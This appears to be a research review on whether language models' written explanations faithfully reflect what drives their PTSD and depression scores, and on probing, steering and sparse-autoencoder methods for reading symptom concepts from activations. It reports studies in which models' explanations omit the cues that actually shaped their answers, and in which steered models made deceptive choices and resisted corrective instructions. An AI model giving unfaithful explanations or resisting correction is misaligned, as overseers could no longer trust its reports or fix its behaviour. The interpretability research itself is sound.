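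The researchers also shortened, reordered or altered the written reasoning and had the models continue from it. Accuracy hardly changed (the median difference was about zero). But the original question was still in the prompt, so a model could work out the answer again. Accuracy can also stay the same when as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

They call reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't affect the answer, and unfaithful if it misdescribes how the model reached the answer. A model might settle on a PTSD score before it writes anything, then correctly report the passages that determined it. Changing the written reason wouldn't change the score, so the reason would be decorative but still faithful.

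*Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares how often a model's explanations mention a piece of information with how much changing that information affects the answer. For one medical question, the patient's living conditions and medical history had the largest effects on Claude's answers, but its explanations often omitted them. The explanations always mentioned the physical examination, which had almost no effect. This is a single example, but it shows that an explanation can sound medically sensible without accurately describing what influenced the answer.

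### Explanations that help predict a model's answers

The best evidence that written explanations can be faithful comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026). They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict the model's answers in similar cases. For example, if a model gives a patient's age as one reason for diagnosing heart disease, an observer should be better able to predict its answer for a younger patient.

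They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, including patients with possible heart disease or diabetes. Five other models predicted each model's answer to the second case, first from its answer to the first case alone and then with its explanation as well. The researchers expressed the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

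If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent, the gain is 30 percent, because accuracy rose by 6 of a possible 20 points. The measured gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. So the explanations seem to contain some information specific to that model, beyond what any sensible explanation would provide.

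But depending on the model, about 5 to 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

These results are compatible with those from the medical exams. An explanation can help predict a model's behaviour even if writing it doesn't affect the answer, and even if it omits a hint that affected the answer. The cases were short profiles with yes-or-no answers, so explanations of severity scores for long, ambiguous interviews may be less informative. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier findings that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so it needs to be tested separately for PTSD scores.

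### Testing the reasons for a PTSD score

The same kinds of change would work with the man who takes the long way round.

| Change | Example | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the cited passage | Remove his sentence about the detour | Whether his avoidance score falls |
| Insert an irrelevant cue | Label the interview "Transcript 78" | Whether the score changes without the rationale mentioning the number |
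| Change the stated reason | Replace it with "The patient reports no avoidance" before the model writes the score | Whether the score follows the new reason |

The first test needs a control, because removing any sentence might shift the score slightly. Suppose the model gives the man a total of 48. If the total falls to 43 without the cited sentence but only to 47 without an uncited sentence of similar length, the cited sentence probably mattered. If it falls to 47 both times, there's no sign that it did. Researchers should also delete all the passages about avoidance together, because the man may describe the same problem more than once.

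PTSD interviews have two advantages over exam questions for this purpose. A total score between 17 and 85 can reveal an effect too small to change a multiple-choice answer. Models are also unlikely to have seen a private interview in training, whereas they may have seen public exam questions and might remember an answer even when a clue is missing.

Deletions can also cause problems. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that altered text may be unnatural enough to trigger unusual model behaviour, and that one part's influence on the model can depend on the other parts. The earlier edit, which gives roadworks as the reason for the detour, would keep the transcript natural.

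Researchers can expose an unfaithful rationale by introducing an irrelevant cue that changes the score and checking whether the rationale mentions it. Passing this test is weak evidence that a rationale is faithful, because the score may depend on another cue that nobody tried. Researchers could start with the answer letters, since Lin found that reversing them changes depression scores. The models Lin tested gave no written reasons, so researchers would have to ask for reasons and see whether any mention the letters.

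Changing a model's stated reason tests whether the written text affects the score. If the score changes to match the altered reason, the model might be using its reasoning, or it might follow any statement placed just before the score. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) uses a test on medical images that could help separate these possibilities. It alters a finding in a model's reasoning, then presents the same altered finding as the model's own, as a senior radiologist's note or as a medical student's. A similar PTSD test could attribute the statement about avoidance to the model or to another rater.

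Outsiders can delete passages and insert cues with any model, including GPT-5. Altering the reasoning midway is straightforward with Llama, but not with GPT-5.

A deletion test can show that the man's sentence about the detour raised his score, but not whether the model responded to the avoidance or simply to another sign of distress. Evidence from inside the model could help distinguish the two, but *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, found no clinical study that measured how far a model's written reasoning diverges from its internal reasoning.

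## Reading symptom concepts from a model's activations

Researchers can test whether a model treats the man's detour as avoidance or merely as distress by recording its activations for his sentence and checking whether they differ from those for other kinds of distress. The most detailed attempt for a mental disorder is a study of depression, in which Zhu and colleagues looked for mood symptoms, physical symptoms and suicidality in the activations of Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model.

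### Building a probe or a direction

The numbers in an activation are unlabelled, so researchers start with texts whose content they already know. To study avoidance, they might collect 200 sentences in which someone avoids reminders of a trauma and 200 in which someone changes plans for an ordinary reason, such as roadworks. They run the model on each sentence and record the activation at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens.

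A linear probe predicts the label from the activation *h*. It multiplies each number in *h* by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{avoidance}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

A difference-of-means direction needs no training. Researchers average the activations for each set of sentences and subtract one average from the other:

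$$\delta = \mu_{\text{avoidance}} - \mu_{\text{ordinary}}$$

If an activation had only two numbers and the averages were (100, 4) and (100, 1), the direction would be their difference, (0, 3). The 100 cancels because both averages include it. A new sentence gets a high score if its activation lies far along the direction.

The direction found for a concept depends on what the concept is compared with. In *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) call a comparison bipolar if it compares a concept with its opposite, such as depression with wellbeing, and unipolar if it compares the concept with its absence. A bipolar direction for depression will include much of the general difference between sad and happy text.

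Both methods assume that a concept occupies a straight line or flat subspace in the model's activation space. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) calls this the linear representation hypothesis.

### Controls for a successful probe

A probe can fit meaningless labels if each activation contains enough numbers. A Gemma-3-27B activation has 5,376 numbers, and Zhu and colleagues built their symptom vectors from 51 excerpts. A linear probe could almost certainly separate 51 excerpts perfectly even with randomly assigned labels. Researchers therefore test probes and directions on new texts, preferably from sources not used to build them.

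Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues did this with 196 sentences about 14 aspects of depression. They left out one aspect at a time and fitted 20 directions to the rest. They then measured how much of the contrast between depressed and non-depressed sentences about the left-out aspect lay along those directions. The average was 82 percent in Llama-3.1-8B but 30 percent in OLMo-3-7B, another open model.

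Shuffled labels provide a second check. Hewitt and Liang introduced it as the "control task" in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorizing words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure, selectivity, as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real labels}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random labels}}$$

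A probe with 90 percent accuracy on the real labels and 85 percent on the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so most of its accuracy could come from memorization.

Shuffling labels can also test whether a probe relies on a particular clue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would succeed from a given point in its reasoning. Success was more common at some points than at others, so a probe might have merely recognized the point. For comparison, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled only among activations from the same point, which left the point as the only useful clue. The real probes beat these controls by an average of .284 AUC in Llama-3.1-8B. A study of symptoms could similarly shuffle labels within each source. If a probe trained on the shuffled labels still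 did well, it would be recognizing the source rather than the symptom.

Style needs its own control because it is easy to read from activations. In *PoolBench* (2026), linear probes consistently detected register, such as formal or informal writing, in all three models tested. In a pilot study by Zhu and colleagues, the activations for one of the six instruments, PROCEED, were separate from those for all the others, regardless of the symptom, because PROCEED consists of bullet-point lists. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4 rewrite every text as a third-person description, and checked and corrected the results.

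Finally, a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories that identifies particular words and gets the category right as a by-product. For PTSD and depression, the obvious rival is general negative emotion. Researchers can build a direction for it, scale it to length 1 as *u*, and remove it from each activation:

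$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

If a probe for avoidance still works on *h'*, it is using more than that direction. But one direction won't capture all negative emotion, just as a short questionnaire doesn't, and the negative emotion still represented in *h'* can help the probe.

Models seem to represent depression and general sentiment in partly overlapping ways. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared the 20 leading directions for each concept in five models, scoring overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Depression and sentiment overlapped by .22 to .33, and each overlapped with political leaning by .04 to .18. Two random sets of 20 directions in Llama would overlap by only about .005. So at least two-thirds of the leading structure for depression lies outside the leading directions for sentiment, although the researchers warn that some of this remainder may reflect topic or wording.

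### Information that a model contains but does not use

Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that the activations contain the information. Each later layer is affected by only some directions in an activation. If a later step depends on *r · h* and a concept varies along a direction *d* with *r · d* = 0, the concept has no effect on that step, even if a probe can read it easily. For example, the activations for the man's sentence presumably also contain the information that he said "don't" rather than "do not", which should not affect his PTSD score.

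A probe's results also depend on which tokens it reads. The model computes the score at the last token, so information about avoidance at the word "site" can affect the score only if attention carries it there. A probe that averages over all tokens can find information that never reaches the last one.

Researchers have found such gaps in practice. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that when a model chose the wrong value from about 50 candidates, a probe on the final layer still recovered the correct value 74 percent of the time. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a model that counts objects in images. Probes could read the count accurately from the final-layer activations for the objects, but those activations had no effect on the answer. Activations in the middle layers did affect the answer, even though probes could barely read the count from them.

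A direction can also mix parts that a model uses with parts it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into learned components. Only 12 of the 100 components most aligned with the probe were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing components that were on both lists flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, while removing the same number that only the probe relied on flipped 6 percent. To find out what a score depends on, researchers have to change the activations, for instance by steering or patching.

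### Symptom vectors from 51 clinical descriptions

Zhu and colleagues took their 51 excerpts from two diagnostic manuals and four other instruments, including the PHQ-9. Two psychiatrists sorted them into 19 about mood, 24 about somatic (physical) symptoms such as poor sleep and fatigue, and 8 about suicidality. The mood group also includes guilt and poor concentration. The rewriting removed severity ratings, so an item on early waking, originally rated from "absent" to "frequent", became a plain description of the symptom.

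The researchers ran these descriptions through the pre-trained version of Gemma, which has had no instruction or safety training, because they worried that such training might distort how the model represents symptoms. The model read the texts but didn't score anyone, so the study tests only whether symptoms can be read from activations. It doesn't test whether a model relies on its representations of symptoms to produce a score.

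Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers, and the researchers recorded activations before the first layer and after each one. At each of these 63 points, they measured the distance between every pair of excerpts and compared the distances between symptom groups with those within groups:

$$F = \frac{B / (3 - 1)}{W / (51 - 3)}$$

Here *B* is the sum of squared distances between the groups, *W* is the sum of squared distances within them, 3 is the number of groups and 51 is the number of excerpts. A higher ratio means the groups are better separated. The researchers shuffled the group labels 9,999 times to see how large the ratio gets by chance. They also excluded any layer where one group was significantly more scattered than another, because unequal scatter can raise the ratio even if the groups have the same center.

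The researchers tried eight ways of measuring distance. Three peaked at layer 21, including the one with the highest value (6.91), so the researchers chose that layer. The other five peaked at layers 35 to 40, where two of them reached 6.35 and 6.37, nearly as high. The three that peaked at layer 21 all use raw distances without adjusting for the length of the activations, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than three. The researchers also chose layer 21 because the groups were more equally scattered there.

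Another reason to be careful with late layers comes from earlier work on the much smaller Gemma-2-2B. Precision Neuro Lab's *Selected Mechanistic Interpretability Tools Showcase* found that in the model's last two layers, the average activations for depression descriptions were closest to nouns for the people or things involved.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the layer 21 activations of all the tokens in each group to get three symptom vectors. The suicidality vector is based on only about 200 words. Roughly 40 percent of the words used for the mood vector come from three long entries from PROCEED, the instrument whose format had caused problems in the pilot.

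### Projecting a passage onto nearly parallel vectors

The researchers then described each new passage as a mixture of the three symptom vectors. If *c* is the passage's average activation, they looked for the coefficients *β* that come closest to

$$c \approx \beta_{\text{mood}}\,v_{\text{mood}} + \beta_{\text{somatic}}\,v_{\text{somatic}} + \beta_{\text{suicidality}}\,v_{\text{suicidality}}$$

The formula for the best fit is

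$$\beta = G^{+} V c, \qquad G = V V^{\top}$$

*V* stacks the three vectors, *G* holds the dot products of each vector with itself and the others, and *G*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *G*, which exists even when *G* has no ordinary inverse. As in a regression, the mood coefficient is how much of the mood vector the fit uses when the other two vectors are also available.

The difficulty is that the symptom vectors are plain averages, not differences. Whatever the model computes for any description of a person stays in all three, so they point in almost the same direction. A two-dimensional example shows the consequence. Let the mood vector be (100, 1) and the suicidality vector (100, −1), which are just over one degree apart. For a passage with activation (*a*, *b*), the coefficients are

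$$\beta_{\text{mood}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{a}{100} + b\right), \qquad \beta_{\text{suicidality}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{a}{100} - b\right)$$

Suppose the second number is 1.9 lower for passages from memoirs and online posts than for clinical descriptions of the same symptom, only because the writing style differs.

| | Activation | Mood coefficient | Suicidality coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
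| Clinical description of low mood | (100, 1) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Clinical description of suicidality | (100, −1) | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Memoir passage about low mood | (100, −0.9) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Online post about suicidality | (100, −2.9) | −0.95 | 1.95 |

The shift is less than 2 percent of the activation's length, but it makes the memoir passage look almost purely suicidal. The same change to the first number would have moved each coefficient by less than .01. Although the error badly distorts both passages' profiles, it doesn't change how they rank on mood or suicidality. The memoir passage still has the higher mood coefficient, and the online post still has the higher suicidality coefficient.

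The condition number of *G*, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, measures how serious this problem can be. In the example, the eigenvalues are 20,000 and 2, so the condition number is 10,000. For the real symptom vectors, it is 14,611.6. A change in the most sensitive direction therefore moves the coefficients about 120 times as much (the square root of the condition number) as an equal change in the least sensitive direction.

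### Whether the pseudoinverse helped

The pseudoinverse, which Zhu and colleagues present as the remedy for this instability, differs from the ordinary inverse only if it treats the smallest eigenvalues as zero. They note that the two are identical when *G* is invertible, and they give no cut-off for small eigenvalues. The default in NumPy, a widely used numerical library for Python, discards only those below 10⁻¹⁵ of the largest. The smallest eigenvalue here is about 7 × 10⁻⁵ of the largest, far above that limit.

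The published coefficients also suggest that the researchers dropped no eigenvalues. With the ordinary inverse, each symptom vector has a coefficient of 1 on its own axis, for a total of 3. Dropping one eigenvalue would leave only two independent dimensions and reduce the total to 2. The median own-axis coefficients of the clinical excerpts were .77, 1.01 and .96, which total 2.74. Medians of separate excerpts won't match the vectors exactly, but 2.74 is much closer to 3 than to 2. The pseudoinverse was therefore probably the same as the ordinary inverse, and just as sensitive to small errors.

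A better remedy might be to subtract the average activation for neutral descriptions of people from each symptom vector and each passage's activation before projecting. The shared part would then mostly cancel, as it does in a difference of means.

### Results on 423 held-out passages

The test set contained 141 passages for each symptom group. They came from *Darkness Visible*, William Styron's memoir of his depression; the textbook *Handbook of Depression*; and Reddit posts that a psychologist had labelled by symptom. About 41 percent came from the textbook, and none came from a clinical interview. The table gives the median coefficients.

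| | Mood | Somatic | Suicidality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages about mood | −.08 | .22 | .85 | .99 |
| Passages about somatic symptoms | −.64 | .74 | .91 | 1.01 |
| Passages about suicidality | −.74 | .34 | 1.40 | 1.00 |

In each column, the matching group has the highest median. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the symptom vectors generalize from clinical instruments to natural writing. The result is a success, since vectors unrelated to the symptoms would be unlikely to give all three groups the highest median in their matching columns.

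Across the rows, however, all three groups have their highest median on suicidality. At least three-quarters of the mood passages had a suicidality coefficient of .66 or more, and at least three-quarters had a mood coefficient of .15 or less, so at least half had both. A clinician who took such a profile at face value would conclude that a patient who had described only sadness or guilt was suicidal and had no mood symptoms. The pattern resembles the two-dimensional example, in which one shift affects every passage from a new kind of source.

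The coefficients also sum to almost exactly 1 for every group, probably because the fit has to reproduce the large part that all the activations share. A passage can then score higher on one symptom only by scoring lower on the others. Someone with severe low mood and severe suicidality would get a middling coefficient on both, but could get the top score for both on the PHQ-9. The coefficients describe a passage's mix of symptoms more than the severity of any of them, and the study didn't test them against severity ratings.

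The sources pose a further problem because they are unevenly spread across the symptom groups.

| | From books | From Reddit | Share from Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages about mood | 141 | 0 | 0% |
| Passages about somatic symptoms | 53 | 88 | 62% |
| Passages about suicidality | 35 | 106 | 75% |

Mood passages could therefore score highest on the mood axis even if the axis only distinguished books from Reddit. The median mood coefficients fall from −.08 for mood passages to −.64 for somatic passages and −.74 for suicidality passages, as the share from Reddit rises. The rewriting standardized pronouns and grammar, but novelists and Reddit users still use different vocabulary. Source is a less plausible explanation for the results on the other two axes. It can't easily explain on its own why somatic passages score highest on the somatic axis, since their share from Reddit lies between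 those of the other groups. Suicidality and somatic passages both come mostly from Reddit, so the large gap between them on the suicidality axis (1.40 and .91) would be surprising if source were the only cause.

The researchers could settle much of this by comparing symptom groups within the books and within Reddit separately. The books contain all three groups, and Reddit has enough somatic and suicidality passages to compare those two.

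### The depression direction

The symptom coefficients make little sense for text that isn't about depression, so Zhu and colleagues also built a direction to identify depressive text. They averaged the three symptom vectors and subtracted the average activation for nine excerpts of positive writing, including classical Chinese poetry, Tolstoy and the US Constitution. They score a passage by the cosine similarity between its average activation and this direction.

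The researchers compared the 423 held-out passages with 423 short accounts of happy moments from HappyDB, a crowdsourced collection. The AUC was .789, so a random depressive passage scored higher than a random happy moment about four times out of five. But the scores fell in a narrow range, with medians of .229 for the depressive passages and .218 for the happy moments. If the two sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, even the best cut-off would misclassify more than a quarter of each set. Zhu and colleagues say the score separates the groups but isn't reliable for individual passages.

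The comparison also doesn't distinguish depression from negative emotion in general. Any direction running from pleasant to unpleasant text would probably separate depressive passages from happy moments. To show that the direction is specific to depression, the researchers would have to include text about grief, anger or fear in people who aren't depressed.

The direction may also partly separate clinical descriptions from other prose, because all the depressive text used to derive it came from clinical instruments and none of the positive text did. The highest-scoring happy moment was "Their sore throat cleared up", which is not depressive but does mention a physical symptom. Clinical-sounding descriptions of healthy people, such as "This person sleeps well and has a good appetite", would be a useful test because they should score low if the direction tracks depression.

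### How models lay out emotions

Other work from 2026 examines how models represent emotion in general, which a symptom direction has to be distinguished from. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to excited. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak and colleagues, 2025) had used linear probes to find where models hold information about emotions and about how people appraise a situation.

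Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, computed difference-of-means directions for 27 emotions by subtracting the average activation for neutral text from each emotion's average. In Llama-3.1-8B, two axes fitted to these directions reproduced the model's own ratings of the emotions' valence (*r* = .97) and arousal (*r* = .87). The axes were fitted to those same 27 emotions, so a test on 44,728 separate words is more informative. The words' positions on the axes correlated with human ratings at up to .71 for valence but only .23 for arousal. The researchers point out that arousal depends more on context, which isolated words lack.

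On their two axes, the emotions formed a rough circle. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) found a V shape instead, with neutral text at the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms. Choi and Weber trained a separate probe for each pair of emotions and treated two emotions as far apart if the probe could easily distinguish them. The map matched human ratings better than maps with shuffled emotion labels at 36 of 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B. It used only text whose emotion the model had identified correctly, about 19 percent of the cases in Gemma. Both shapes have precedents in psychology, and the two studies processed the activations so differently that their maps may not conflict.

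A third study suggests that Zhu and colleagues' choice of layer may not carry over to other models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated Anthropic's study of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two small open models, Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B. The main axis among the emotions correlated with human valence ratings at up to .83 in Gemma and .76 in Apertus. The correlation peaked at layers 13 to 16 in Gemma and then collapsed, but in Apertus it was near zero until about layer 17 and then rose sharply.

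The texts used to build the directions mattered too. Van der Ben and colleagues had each of the two models write a set of stories, then tested both models on both sets. With stories by Gemma, the second axis correlated with human arousal ratings at up to .45, compared with .21 at most for stories by Apertus. A weak arousal axis can therefore result from the texts rather than the model. The team also removed the directions in which neutral stories varied most, a control that could help with symptom vectors.

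These findings matter for PTSD because valence alone can't separate it from depression. Both involve unpleasant feelings, but PTSD symptoms such as being on guard and startling easily involve high arousal, while depressive symptoms such as fatigue and loss of interest are closer to low arousal. Testing a symptom direction against a valence direction is therefore only a first step. Arousal might distinguish the disorders, but researchers recover it less reliably than valence. They could also compare symptom directions with a large set of emotion directions in the same model. Hugging Face's *Gemma Emotion Vectors* provides 171 emotion directions for Gemma-2-27B, also a pre-trained model.

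### The state of the evidence on PTSD

No published study appears to have examined a model's activations while it scored PTSD. Kaliosis and colleagues analysed only the outputs of their language models. Their supervised comparison model is in effect a probe of RoBERTa. Its correlation with the PCL shows that RoBERTa's activations contain information about PCL answers, but a mixture of distress, age and topics specific to these responders could explain some of that correlation. The probe also provides no information about Llama or GPT-5, which produced their scores without it.

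Chen and colleagues likewise trained classifiers to detect PTSD in the DAIC-WOZ interviews using embeddings, which are numerical summaries of text taken from inside a model. They tested how well the classifiers detect PTSD but didn't examine what information the classifiers use. For depression, Onysk and Huys (2025) used language models to quantify 704 people's own narratives, and found that the structure of these measures closely resembled that of standard mood questionnaires. These narratives are closer to patients' speech than textbook excerpts are, but the study doesn't concern PTSD either.

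The most specific finding about PTSD is a small one, a sparse autoencoder feature in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of model components, lists the feature as making the words "PTSD", "flashbacks" and "nightmares" more likely. It comes from the input to the first layer, before the model has combined information across words. It shows that the model associates these words, not that it represents how severe someone's PTSD is.

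A study of PTSD scoring could start with Llama-3.1-70B and the World Trade Center interviews. It would need to record activations while the model processes the scoring prompt, including those at the last token before each score. For avoidance, the detours around the disaster site and around roadworks would make a well-matched pair, because they differ in little but the reason for the detour.

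## Breaking activations into symptom features

Probes and symptom vectors test for concepts that researchers choose beforehand. For example, a probe for avoidance would not reveal whether a model's PTSD scores depend partly on mentions of lawyers or hospital appointments. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large set of directions, called features, from many activations, without researchers specifying the concepts first. It describes each activation as a sum of a few of these features.

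### Rebuilding an activation from a few features

An encoder turns an activation *h* into a list of feature activations *z*, and a decoder rebuilds *h* from that list:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, so each feature is either off or on to some degree. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features' directions, each of length 1. Training minimizes

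$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activation. The second is a penalty on the total feature activation, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the network could use every feature a little for every text, and no feature would need to correspond to anything recognizable. A common variant called TopK replaces the penalty by keeping only the *k* most active features.

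Suppose an activation has two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the autoencoder has learned three features:

$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}\left(a - \tfrac{3}{4}b\right), \quad z_2 = \text{ReLU}\left(b - \tfrac{4}{3}a\right), \quad z_3 = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 2)$$

The three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). We might label them "avoiding something", "a disaster" and "avoiding reminders of a disaster", based on the sentences that activate them.

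| What the man describes | Activation | Avoiding something | A disaster | Avoiding reminders of a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detour around roadworks | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The day of the attacks | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A detour so that he doesn't see the site | (3, 4) | 0 | 0 | 5 |

For the last sentence, the decoder multiplies 5 by (0.6, 0.8) and gets back (3, 4) exactly. Activations of 3 and 4 on the two general features would also give (3, 4), but they add up to 7, so the penalty would be larger than for the single specific feature. The feature for avoiding something is therefore off, even though the man in the sentence is plainly avoiding something. Researchers call this feature absorption.

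The features of a newly trained autoencoder have no labels. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to label them. A language model reads texts on which a feature is strongly active and texts on which it isn't, and proposes a concept that only the active texts share. A language model then marks which other texts contain that concept, and researchers check how well the marks match the feature's activations.

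### Finding cues nobody thought to test

Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering concepts that researchers don't already have in mind. For known concepts, simpler methods often do at least as well. In one evaluation they review, with 113 classification tasks, classifiers using autoencoder features did no better than classifiers using Gemma-2-9B's activations directly. This is expected, because rebuilding an activation from a few features loses some of its information. A probe is probably the better tool for testing whether a model represents avoidance.

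An autoencoder could help expose shortcuts that nobody suspects, such as the one in Ellie's follow-up questions, which several teams had missed. For example, researchers could run Llama-3.1-70B on the World Trade Center interviews and look for features that go with higher PTSD scores among people with the same PCL total. If one feature seemed to respond to mentions of lawyers, people could mark every such mention in the transcripts and check whether those interviews have higher scores. Peng and colleagues emphasize this kind of check because it doesn't depend on the feature, so it can reveal that the feature was labeled wrongly.

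A related method would work even for closed models. *In your own words* (2026) used an OpenAI model to turn each free-text survey answer into an embedding of 3,072 numbers, then trained autoencoders on the embeddings. The same could be done with interviews to find themes that are more common when GPT-5 gives high scores, although this would reveal nothing about GPT-5's own activations.

In *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition*, Onysk and Huys (2025) asked participants to describe their own depression symptoms by answering eight open questions based on PHQ-9 items. They ran a language model on the answers and trained an autoencoder both to rebuild the model's activations and to predict participants' PHQ-9 item scores. In people left out of training, the predictions correlated with the real item scores at about .6 or more. Changing the activations with this autoencoder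 also shifted the model's questionnaire answers. Like any supervised model, the autoencoder could have learned general distress rather than specific symptoms.

### Twelve symptoms in twelve models

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, also trained autoencoders with labels, but to find out whether language models can carry out computations like those behind a mental disorder. Their study involved no patients or assessments.

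Lee and colleagues started from the network theory of psychopathology, which one of them, Denny Borsboom, set out in 2017. It treats a disorder as a set of symptoms that keep one another going. Guilt can lead to low mood, low mood to hopelessness, and hopelessness to more guilt, so the symptoms can persist after the original trigger has gone. They chose the theory partly because it can apply to a system without a body or feelings. They looked for symptom features that activate one another in cycles, then checked whether these cycles led to problem behaviour and resistance to correction.

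The study tested twelve open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, and mainly reports results for Qwen3-32B. The twelve symptoms form six opposing pairs.

| | Depression | Mania |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | Depressed mood | Manic mood |
| View of self | Low self-esteem | Grandiosity |
| Bias | Negativity | Positivity |
| Morality | Guilt | Lack of remorse |
| Risk | Risk-aversion | Risk-seeking |
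| Aggression | Self-harm | Hostility |

The researchers left out poor sleep, which a program can't have, and apathy, which is normal for a program. They also left out slowed movement and impaired attention. A model that scores patients would need to recognise all four symptoms.

Their autoencoder takes the average activation *x* of a sentence's tokens. Its first twelve features double as classifiers, one for each symptom, and its loss has three parts:

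$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x, \hat x) + \text{BCE}(y, \hat y) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k \|u_k\|_1$$

MSE is the error in rebuilding the activation. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, penalizes wrong predictions $\hat y$ of the symptom labels *y*. The last term encourages sparsity, where *m* is the number of features and $u_k$ is the direction of feature *k*.

Zhu and colleagues built their symptom vectors from clinical descriptions, whereas language models wrote and labelled all of Lee's training sentences. Sentences that express or acknowledge a symptom count as positive examples, but those that analyse or deny it do not. This is sensible because a feature that responded only to the word "guilty" would also be active for "I don't feel guilty". For Qwen3-32B, F1 ranged from .83 to 1.00 across the symptoms and the four layers tested. The paper's statistical notes list these results under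 training data, so the scores may overstate accuracy on new text.

The researchers also tested the features on sentences that express a symptom at one of three levels: none, low or high. Feature activations correlated with intensity, which severity scoring would require. But GPT-4.1 wrote these sentences too, and the researchers kept only those that both GPT-4.1 and Gemini labelled with the intended intensity. Patients, like the man who takes the long way round, often express symptoms less clearly than these sentences do.

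### The 50-step question task

Lee and colleagues next steered the models, which means that they added a symptom's direction to the activations while a model was writing:

$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda_j \frac{\|h\|}{\|u_j\|}\,u_j$$

A strength $\lambda_j$ of 0.4 adds a vector 40 percent as long as the activation. For each symptom and model, the researchers chose the strength that had the largest effect without making the text incoherent.

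At each of 50 steps, the model answered the same 30 questions about itself, such as "Are you generally sad and depressed?" The prompt described it as an AI agent capable of subjective experience. For each question, the prompt also included the other 29 questions with the model's answers from the previous step, but left out its previous answer to the current question so that it couldn't repeat it. The researchers steered the answers to four of the 30 questions towards one symptom in steps 1 to 25, then stopped steering for steps 26 to 50.

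Steering towards one depression symptom gradually activated the others, and many stayed active after the steering stopped. The mania symptoms did the same. Effects between the two clusters were weaker, and the correlations between them were mostly negative. A causal analysis of the first 25 steps also found that most of the links, including many cycles, were within the clusters. Activation spread and persisted more in larger models.

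Only the text of the answers carries over from one step to the next. At step 26, the model reads 29 answers, many of them gloomy, and writes another that fits. Steering caused the gloom, but the text in the prompt sustains it. The experiment therefore shows that a model becomes more likely to express low mood when it reads its own expressions of guilt, not that a depressed state persists inside it. The separation between the clusters is also partly built in, because the symptoms are opposites and few answers could express both risk-aversion and risk-seeking.

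Steering also changed the models' decisions in simulations of a conversation with someone seeking help and a game about collecting resources. Models steered towards negativity made fewer helpful choices and more aggressive, deceptive, apologetic and avoidant ones.

### Resistance to corrective instructions

To test resistance to an instruction such as "You should respond in a normal and neutral way," the researchers gave the models two kinds of answer history and then added the instruction. One kind came from steps 25 and 50 of the question task, when several related symptoms were active together. For the other, they steered all 30 answers towards a single symptom. Total feature activation was similar in both.

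The instruction reduced the symptom activations less when several symptoms were active. In one example, a model answered that it didn't experience self-esteem when given a single-symptom history, but described itself as unworthy of positive experience when given a joint history. Larger models followed the instruction better overall, but the gap between the single-symptom and joint conditions grew with model size.

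Three of the larger models wrote these histories, and all twelve models read them. So for at least nine models, the symptoms that resisted correction came from text that other models wrote.

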